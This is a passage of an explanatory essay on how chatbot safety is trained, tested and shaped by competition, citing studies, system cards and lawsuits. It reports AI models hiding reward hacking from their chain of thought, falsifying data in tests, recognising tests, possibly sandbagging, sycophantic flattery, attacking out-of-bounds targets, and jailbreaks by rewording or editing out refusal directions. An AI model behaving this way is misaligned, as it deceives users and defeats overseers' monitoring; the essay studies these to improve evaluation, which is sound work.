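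The researchers then looked inside the models for three qualities. They wanted refusal to be spread over many components, so that an attacker couldn't disable it by targeting a few. They also wanted to be able to strengthen it without harming other abilities, and to correct it with small edits. No training method provided all three. When they pushed the example-trained Llama towards refusing, its score on the knowledge test fell from 35.5% to zero. In the preference-trained Gemma, refusal was spread evenly, but the model refused almost a third of the harmless requests, and adjusting a single component didn't fix that.

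Training with reasons did change how refusal worked. In all three models, the refusal directions from the other two methods resembled each other more than either resembled the one from training with reasons. But these are small models, and the study left out the reinforcement learning that large developers use heavily. The study is a useful warning against assuming that training with reasons is enough, but it is too limited to rule that out.

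### What later training undoes

Fine-tuning can strip out a model's safeguards, and it can weaken them by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Gemma on several kinds of data and then measured how often the models gave harmful answers. They repeated each run with a constraint that discouraged large changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens:

| Data used for fine-tuning | Llama 2 | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma | Gemma, constrained |
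|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | – | 1.8% | – |
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

A firm that fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise its meetings could have unintentionally produced a model that helped with nearly one in four harmful requests. Gemma barely changed when trained on the same data, so the risk from fine-tuning on harmless data varies greatly between models.

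The constraint worked well and usually interfered little with what the models learned, although Llama 2 scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% in mathematics. Its success also supports the idea that these models' safety depended heavily on the first few words of their responses. But the constraint helps only if whoever runs the training uses it. A company that fine-tunes its own closed model for customers can require it, while someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can ignore it, or skip training altogether and edit out the refusal direction.

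Tamper-resistant training tries to build protection into the weights before release, so that later fine-tuning removes it only slowly. Qi and colleagues' recovery training had a little of this effect. The model lost less of its safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data still broke its safety, though in several cases less completely than before. A tamper-resistant method would also have to resist direct edits like those of Arditi and colleagues, which need no training.

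Data filtering leaves dangerous material out of training, so the model has less to reveal if someone removes its refusals. An attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge, which should make filtering, where feasible, more durable than refusal training. Filtering helps less when a chatbot can search the web for the missing material.

Filtering out bad behaviour is harder still. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes an experiment with a GPT-4.1 model made misaligned by fine-tuning on insecure code. The researchers had it produce sequences of numbers, discarded any that contained numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could become misaligned too, although a person reading the data would have seen only numbers. A developer who trains one model on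 another's output therefore can't rely on inspecting the data. The result is no argument against filtering out dangerous knowledge, because such sequences couldn't teach a model to make a poison.

Some users of an open-weight model will remove its refusals, so its knowledge and capabilities matter more than its behavior at release.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Training can also change the signs of a problem without fixing the problem. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts) accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest it became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

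If the run began with 100 shortcuts and the 26% rise means it ended with 126, unmentioned shortcuts would have increased from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted the telltale words would have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The misplaced penalty therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them, though one small run isn't enough to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Larger models may be quite capable of leaving such mentions out of their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes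 that the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of how well models control their chain of thought.

If the judge used in refusal training rewards cautious wording, the model may learn to sound cautious while still giving harmful help.

### Telling a disposition from a habit

A habit depends on surface features, such as an alarming word or a familiar format, whereas a disposition to avoid harm should depend on whether harm is likely. Researchers can test which of the two a model has learned by changing the surface features while holding the likelihood of harm fixed, or the reverse. *Why do models task game*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, used a similar approach to study cheating. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro cheated depended on the information it was given about oversight, the grader's ability and the reward for partial success, but a crude habit would not have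 varied with these.

Refusal often fails this kind of test. When Uppaal and colleagues reworded ambiguous requests without changing their meaning, the safety of the answers changed in a quarter of the sets of rewordings. The facts a model responds to also matter. If it refused less often when given evidence that nobody was checking, its behaviour would be general and sensitive to circumstances, but it would reflect a disposition to avoid getting caught.

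How easily fine-tuning removes a behaviour is poor evidence of how broad that behaviour was. GPT-4o behaved well across a wide range of subjects before Betley and colleagues damaged that behaviour by fine-tuning it on insecure code, so a broad disposition can also be fragile. People who use ChatGPT through the website can't retrain it, so the range of situations in which it behaves well matters more to them than whether that behaviour would survive further training.

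The most informative experiment would leave a whole subject out of safety training. For example, a developer could teach a model the principles and reasons using examples about fraud, weapons and self-harm but none about eating disorders, then compare it with a copy that was also trained on eating disorder examples. The tests would need to cover long conversations, unfamiliar formats and answers that had already started badly. If both models did equally well on eating disorders, it would be hard to attribute the first model's behaviour to habit.

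## Whether testing can show that a chatbot is reliable

To produce a safety score, testers collect a set of prompts, have the chatbot respond to each one, and give the responses to a grader, usually another language model applying a written policy. The score is the share of responses the grader accepts. If a chatbot responds to 1,000 harmful requests and the grader rejects 12 of the responses, the score is 98.8%.

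That score covers 1,000 answers, but readers want to know about answers the chatbot hasn't given yet. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a drug trial, where the survival rate among the trial's patients matters mainly as an estimate for future patients. An estimate for a chatbot needs a definition of harm, a description of the requests it covers, and the conditions of use, such as how many tries a user gets. The definition also has to be sensible. If testers counted an answer as unsafe whenever it contained the word "hibiscus", their score would be exact and repeatable but wouldn't measure safety.

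### Failures too rare to see

A chatbot with a perfect test score can still fail. If every answer has the same chance *p* of being harmful and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, statisticians can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three".

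After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03%, which would allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion similar conversations. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a test with no failures supports one failure rate over another twice as high. Passing all 520 prompts in a test set the size of AdvBench is about 14 times as likely for a model with a failure rate of 0.5% as for one with a rate of 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. The same result is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Even passing 100,000 prompts is less than twice as likely at the lower rate if the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000.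 Kaur concludes that current test sets are large enough for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer trials. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. Testers would need about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts to learn as much about a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would succeed against 90% of both kinds of model, testers learn nothing from its failure about whether the model is safe.

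Testers need to show that their attacks work on weak models and fail on strong ones. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks only partly pass this check. Hundreds of them worked on Grok 4.5, but none worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though AISI's experts jailbroke it.

### Estimating rare failures

A test that takes one answer per prompt misses most rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to small open-weight models. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered each request once, both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they answered each request 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%, so the two models differed in their rare failures despite having the same single-answer score.

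Taking 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Angell and colleagues' cheaper method, importance sampling, starts by making an unsafe copy of the model. They push the copy's internal activity away from refusal, so that harmful answers become common, and then correct for how much more likely each answer has become. With *k* answers from the copy, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the original is

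(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × P_original(*x*) / P_copy(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the grader considers answer *x* harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose the copy gives 500 answers, 250 of them harmful, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, so the 250 add up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original would most likely have contained no failures. In practice the weights vary between answers, which makes the estimate noisier. Even so, the method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

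These estimates can also help predict failures on untested prompts. If a share *F* of prompts have a failure probability below some danger level, the chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who sends 5,000 prompts has a 99% chance of sending at least one dangerous prompt. Angell and colleagues used estimates from 30% of their prompts to predict this kind of risk for the other 70%, and the predictions held up well. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest failure probability in a sample rises predictably with the number of prompts. They used this pattern to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

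This is the best reply to the problem of rare failures, at least for a low average failure rate. But the forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones, and an attacker will try to find ones that don't. Angell and colleagues' method also requires the model's weights, so OpenAI could use it on GPT-6 Astra but an outsider couldn't. The researchers have tried it only on single messages to models that don't reason before answering.

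### The same request in other words

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, took requests for things like ransom notes and malware that two older OpenAI models had refused, and tried 25 variations of each, 3,274 runs in all. Some variations gave the model a role, for example, or made the request hypothetical. The last row of the table shows what would have happened if every variation had had the same independent chance of getting through:

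| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Variations the model refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Requests with at least one variation that got through | 31.8% | 27.7% |
| The same share, if failures were spread at random | 74% | 67% |

A refusal rate of about 95% therefore did not show that roughly three in ten requests had a version that worked at least partly. More encouragingly, it also did not show that the failures were concentrated in certain requests and that most requests never got through. Variations on requests for ransomware text succeeded 24% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 16% on GPT-4o, while requests for malware code never succeeded.

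The one-in-three figure probably overstates the danger. It includes partial help, and some variations asked only for a general description of what the original request sought, which might deserve a fuller answer. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they might also have answered a few requests on a second try without any rewording. The models are old, so the result is more useful for understanding measurement than for judging current products.

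Angell and colleagues found much larger effects in small models. They had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to get around any safeguards. In one case, swapping in near-synonyms raised Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The lower figure is very rough because the researchers could check such small probabilities against only 10,000 ordinary samples, but the increase is enormous even if that figure is off by a factor of 100.

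Newer research suggests that misunderstanding isn't the main reason. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, wrote abstract and more specific versions of 120 harmful requests and gave them to 25 models or model configurations. They asked each model to state what the user wanted, and compared its answers only where it had correctly identified the aim of both versions. The refusal rate was 17.5 percentage points lower for the specific versions, even though the aim was the same and the added context gave no practical instructions. Harmful cooperation rose by about 11 points, though that estimate is less certain. The automated labels matched people's on only about 77% of refusal judgements in a deliberately difficult sample, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

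Testers can try many wordings of each request and report the share of requests that the model handles safely in every wording. That would support a claim of consistency, which a single average can't do. They also have to be careful with the rule of three, which assumes that trials are independent. Ten thousand clean trials that use 25 wordings of each of 400 requests don't meet that assumption. If the wordings of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the result is closer to 400 clean trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.75%, not 0.03%.

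### Mistakes by the grader

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders' judgments with people's on 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave under attack. On a sample of half harmful and half harmless answers, the graders did little better than chance. One widely used grader was right 45% of the time about one model's answers to direct requests and 58% of the time about another's.

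However, the researchers had people label only answers that a separate grader had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test and are easy to grade. The result therefore shows that graders are bad at sorting suspicious answers, but not that a typical safety score is no better than chance. It also can't show how often graders miss real harm, because nobody labelled the unflagged answers. Better evidence on that comes from FAR.AI's check of its own graders, which missed nearly a quarter of the answers that people considered real jailbreaks.

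False alarms distort low failure rates the most. Suppose 10 answers in 10,000 are harmful, and the grader catches 8 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 108 answers, and the model will appear to fail more than ten times as often as it does. False alarms can also make an attack seem more successful than it is. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a method that tries many variations seemed to be the most successful attack, but it came last once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Each variation was another chance to produce a harmless answer that the grader would mistake for a harmful one.

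OpenAI had to correct a mistake of this kind. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 0.868 for hate, compared with 0.943 for the model's predecessor, so the failure rate seemed to have more than doubled. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing forbidden material, and its policy allows such translations. Developers may be less likely to check a surprisingly good score than a surprisingly bad one, so mistakes that raise a model's score could last longer.

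Using several graders helps only to a limited extent. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged answers before counting an attack as successful, and correcting the success rate for the grader's known errors. They also selected 41 kinds of request that are easier to grade, which raised average accuracy to 70%. Limiting a test to those requests makes comparisons fairer, but it would miss harms that are hard to recognise.

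For a product with few failures, people can read every flagged answer. In the example above, they would read 108 answers and find the 8 real failures. They would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many failures the grader missed. If the grader misses a fifth of all failures at random, a clean result on 10,000 answers still gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.04%, only slightly higher than with a perfect grader. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, a clean result provides no evidence about how often that kind occurs, however many answers are graded.

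### Hard tests and ordinary conversations

On OpenAI's difficult test conversations, 17.8% of GPT-5.5's answers broke the company's harassment policy. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of replies would do so in ordinary use, even without filters or other safeguards. The test rate is more than 300 times higher because OpenAI built the test, like its mental-health tests, around cases that earlier models had handled badly, whereas it built the estimate to resemble everyday traffic.

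OpenAI made the estimate by taking recent conversations with GPT-5.4, removing identifying details, and having GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each one. An automated system then labelled the replies. Using real conversations avoids the main weakness of an invented test set, which is having to guess what users ask. The results are also the most direct evidence available before release for a low average failure rate.

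The method has its own biases. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 rewrite its own replies, the results sometimes differed noticeably from what the same model had done in real use. Users' habits also change over time. All the earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, so the estimate can't show whether the new model's own earlier replies would have led to a worse conversation. Three months later, OpenAI estimated a harassment rate of about 0.009% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but predicted that it would break the rules about as often overall as GPT-5.5. Much of the apparent sixfold improvement in the harassment rate may therefore come from changes in the traffic or the method. OpenAI calls the method experimental and mainly trusts it to show whether a new model will be much worse than the old one.

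An average over ordinary traffic is also a poor measure of how a chatbot handles determined attackers, because they send so few of the messages. A deliberately hard test is more relevant for judging resistance to attack.

Scores from different tests are rarely comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that no doctor would compare two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, yet studies of jailbreaks often do something similar. An attack with a 2% chance of working on each try has a 64% success rate if testers try it 50 times per request and count any success. Companies also differ in what their policies forbid, how their graders apply those policies, and whether they test the bare model or the finished product. A safer chatbot can easily score worse if its company has a stricter policy.

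OpenAI's own scores can be compared only within one system card, partly because OpenAI drops tests that its models pass too easily. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it replaced its jailbreak test with a harder one, in which the attacker adapts over several turns. Keeping the old test would have made the scores comparable with earlier ones, but the test had become too easy to be useful. Comparing companies requires one outside team to test them all in the same way, as FAR.AI did.

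### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a chatbot behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. But GPT-6 Astra often notices that it may be in a test. Apollo Research, which checks models for deception, found remarks about this in 41% of Astra's written reasoning at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 51%. Astra rarely misbehaved in Apollo's tests. In one, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that these low rates weren't substantial evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere, because Astra was so often aware that it might be in a test and the testing lasted only three days.

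Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes attacked targets that were out of bounds. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the setting was fake. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody could get hurt, the results would be much weaker evidence of danger in real use. AISI doesn't yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

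More testing doesn't fix this. Kaur argues that if a model classifies its situation as a test once and then follows a "test" policy throughout, everything testers learn depends on that one classification. Ten thousand good answers might then show little more than that the model detected the test and identified what the testers wanted.

Most of this evidence comes from tests of a model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its permissions. A chatbot may just as easily recognise a blunt request for a bomb recipe as a test, but if it refuses for that reason, it may well refuse a real request too, because the two look alike. Long simulated conversations are more likely to mislead, because a chatbot could take more care with a slightly artificial user than with a real one.

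Testers can make the test look like real use. OpenAI did this by replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with new models. Astra's reasoning suggested that it was aware of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%. Both rates are well below those that Apollo found. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed signs of awareness, Astra received 57% fewer, so its expressed awareness doesn't explain its better results. Astra could also have been aware of being tested in other tasks without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that its reasoning reveals less about its behaviour than earlier models' reasoning did.

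A model might also deliberately do badly on tests, for example to hide a dangerous ability. OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch GPT-6 Astra doing this covertly. Developers rely partly on such tests to decide how strong their safeguards should be, so a capable model that did this undetected could be left with too little protection.

### Putting the evidence together

No single test can deal with all of rare failures, changes in wording, bad graders and test awareness. A safety case tries to combine several kinds of evidence into one written argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Each step of the argument has its own evidence, so a critic can see which step is weakest.

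A safety case that combines separate measurements can support a lower average failure rate than direct testing could. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous request, the model answers at most 0.3% of such requests, and a filter misses at most 10% of the harmful answers. Multiplying the three gives at most 0.3 harmful answers per million conversations. To establish that rate by testing random conversations, the developer would need about ten million without a harmful answer. But the multiplication assumes that the model and filter fail independently. If the filter misses every harmful answer the model gives, the rate is ten times higher. A safety case can only state this assumption, so the developer still has to test the model and filter together.

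Outside audits are better suited to claims about resistance to attack. Auditors can bring prompts that the developer never trained against, and they have less reason to stop looking once the results are good. The value of a clean audit depends on the auditors' skill, time and access, and three days is short. It also depends on whether the company knows it is being tested. The companies did not know when GAO's investigators got attack plans out of four chatbots. An audit can support, at most, a statement such as "this team, with this access, found nothing in 200 hours". That helps someone estimate how hard the product is to break, but it can't establish that nobody will break it.

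Live monitoring avoids several problems with tests because it covers real users and a huge number of conversations. If a chatbot fails in 0.03% of a billion conversations, a monitor that catches only half the failures will still find 150,000 of them, whereas a test of 10,000 similar conversations would find only about three. With that many cases, a developer could compare failure rates by topic, language and length of conversation to check whether they are consistently low as well as low on average. The audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash worked in much the same way on a small scale.

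Monitors make mistakes too. If the same monitor also flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, it will raise about a million false alarms, and only about 13% of its flags will be correct. People would have to check a sample before trusting the totals. Monitors are also worse at catching problems that their instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested this on GPT-5.5's coding work by removing the description of each known kind of misbehaviour from its monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases as at least moderately severe, but it put fewer than half at the level that people normally review.

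Monitoring also finds failures only after they have reached users. A developer can limit the damage by releasing a model to a small group first, but rare failures are harder to detect in a smaller sample.

None of this helps much in showing whether an open-weight model stays safe after further training, since its developer can't monitor altered copies that people run privately. *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a quick way to screen such copies by measuring how closely their internal response to harmful requests matches the original model's. Across 18 altered models, the score ranked 83% of pairs in the same order as a full behavioural test. At least one model scored as considerably safer than it behaved, and the researchers say the score isn't a probability of safety. It could help someone decide which copies to test first, but they would still have to test them.

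## How competition between developers affects safety practice

Good tests make a chatbot safer only if its developer runs them before release and acts on the results. This work takes time, and a company that delays a release to do it may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some people therefore think developers already know how to make chatbots much safer and mainly lack a strong enough incentive to do it.

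In FAR.AI's tests, finding a universal jailbreak was far cheaper on Grok 4.5 than on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already published two designs for its classifiers, so Grok's developer could have read how to build something similar. It would still have needed staff, data and computing, and a reason to spend them on safeguards rather than on a more capable model.

### A race that neither side wants

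Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this kind of argument into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The model describes a race to build the first extremely powerful AI, but they think it also fits other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

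Suppose there are two developers, μ and *e* are both 1, and neither developer knows how capable either of them is. With *e* at 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. If *s* is the share of its planned testing that a developer completes, the model gives these results:

| Testing by A | Testing by B | Value A expects | Value B expects | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |
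| 80% | 100% | 0.54 | 0.32 | 14% |
| 80% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 70% | 80% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 26% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |

When both developers test fully, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected value of 0.50. If A skips a fifth of its testing, its chance of winning rises to 68% and its expected value rises to about 0.54 (0.68 × 0.8). B's expected value falls to 0.32, but B can raise it to 0.40 by making the same cut. A then gains by cutting again, and the cuts continue until both do half the testing they planned. They stop there because a developer that moved alone to 40% or 60% would lower its expected value from 0.25 to about 0.24. Both developers end up with half the value they would have had if neither had cut testing.

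For *n* teams that don't know anyone's capability, the level at which the cuts stop is

*s* = μ / (*en*),

or full safety if that comes to 1 or more. The result is very sensitive to these numbers. Halving the enmity in the example, or doubling μ so that skill matters more than haste, brings both developers back to full testing. With five developers instead of two, testing falls to 20%.

Disaster also becomes more likely when developers know one another's progress. In the example, the chance rises from 50% to 67% if each developer knows its own capability and the other's. The more capable developer always wins in this version and sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, so it takes very few precautions when it is only just ahead.

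### What the model leaves out

Several of the model's assumptions don't fit chatbots well. It describes a single race with one winner, but chatbot companies sell competing products at the same time and release new ones every few months. A disaster in the model hurts every team equally, but when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, much of the blame falls on the company that made it. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a later race model in which only developers who ignore safety bear the risk. It also assumes that safety precautions cost money as well as slowing development, and it treats races that will end soon separately from those that will last a long time.

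The 2013 model also leaves out customers, and adding them to the example makes developers test much more. Suppose full testing earns a developer an extra 0.2 from customers who prefer a safer product, whether or not the developer wins the race, and partial testing earns proportionately less. Both developers then settle at 70% testing instead of 50%. If the extra reward is 0.5, both test fully.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the usual assumptions about a race to build human-level AI overrate the prize and underrate the dangers, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Under those assumptions, it says, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether chatbot developers have reason to race therefore depends on how much they gain from being early compared with being safe.

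### The case for a race to the top

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the rewards for safety are larger than people realise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts a good practice puts pressure on others to match it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

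Businesses have their own reasons to want a dependable chatbot. A bank whose assistant explains how to commit fraud will be held responsible, whoever trained the model. But customers also dislike needless refusals, which Anthropic tried to reduce when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards. Commercial pressure can therefore make safeguards more accurate or simply weaker, and customers will notice a needless refusal much more easily than a missing protection.

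Safety practices spread between firms. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later built classifiers similar to Anthropic's to guard against bioweapons. Anthropic's example probably helped, but the British government was also asking leading developers for safety policies before its AI summit that November, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

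Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, which he calls "very real". He admits that his strategy works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By OpenAI's count, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

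OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.64. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65. The two answers tie at 40%, so a small change in weighting around that point can reverse which one the model learns to give.

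The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned with its tone and didn't flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company had to choose between its testers' impressions and its users' approval, and it released the update.

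OpenAI's account of sycophancy in GPT-4o is good evidence that a measure of popularity outweighed an expert warning. It is weaker evidence about competition, because it mentions no rival or deadline. A company without competitors would also want people to like its product, though one with competitors has more to lose if they don't. The failure was also partly technical, since a sycophancy test might have turned a vague impression into a result that was harder to overrule. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which reproduces OpenAI's first explanation, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

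OpenAI corrected the mistake within days, which is what you would expect if concern for reputation keeps developers careful. Users could see this failure for themselves, but they were much less likely to notice that safeguards weakened in very long conversations. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that problem only in the week the Raine family sued.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trials with users looked good. In August 2026 it again gave reassuring evidence more weight than worrying evidence, releasing GPT-5.6 Sol despite its worse results on self-harm because trials with real users looked good. Its reason was better than in 2025, since the company was now counting bad responses instead of asking whether people liked the model.

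### Grok and the price of weak safeguards

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has had several public failures. In May 2025 it raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its system prompt. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code and instructions around the model. The company launched its next model, Grok 4, a day after those posts. The timing looks hasty, but it doesn't show that competition caused the failure or that a later launch would have prevented it.

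A larger scandal followed in January 2026, when sexualised images that Grok had made of people without their consent, including underage teenagers, caused an international uproar (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). X had built Grok's image editor into the social network, so a stranger could take a photo from someone's post, sexualise it, and circulate the result on the same site (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

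Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, is one of the people suing xAI and X Corp. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports her allegation that users asked Grok to alter a photo she had posted, and that it replied with images of her in lingerie and without her hijab. She says that after she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. No court has ruled on these claims. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that in a separate case, a proposed class action brought by women, a federal judge in California refused to pause the suit or move it to Texas.

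On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI and X. According to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026), these are the first state lawsuits against the company and concern Grok's "spicy mode". The states allege that the company deliberately removed safeguards from the image generator (Focal News, *Virginia and Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok's Sexualized Imagery*, 2026). The company says it condemns such content and will pursue the people responsible. In July it had already sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, 2026).

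Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026) reports a further allegation that the company profited from the feature. If the states prove this, they will have shown a commercial motive, but not that rivals forced the company to offer the feature, because other developers faced the same competition and many of them block all intimate images. A company might still use weak restrictions to stand out by offering what its competitors refuse. Competition could then lead one developer to loosen its safeguards and another to tighten them.

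The suits also show how slowly this incentive works. The two states sued ten months after the uproar, and a judgment may be years away. The suits' effect depends on the legal claim. Popular AI reports that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about their safeguards. A developer could avoid that charge in future by promising less. Oregon also claims that releasing Grok without adequate protections itself broke the state's trade law. If that claim succeeds, developers would have a reason to improve the product.

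Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users make sexualised images of people without their consent, and the companies behind them face fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). A ban like this changes companies' financial incentives before anyone has to prove in court that they deceived their customers.

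### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' own documents provide the clearest evidence that competition affects safety policy. On 15 April 2025 OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks. The framework states that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". OpenAI reasons that such a release would increase the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, and so limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

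OpenAI can invoke the clause only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. If safeguards were scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 30, the last condition would let OpenAI drop to 31. That is milder than the race model, in which each developer gains by going below the other, but it means the least careful company could set the standard for the rest.

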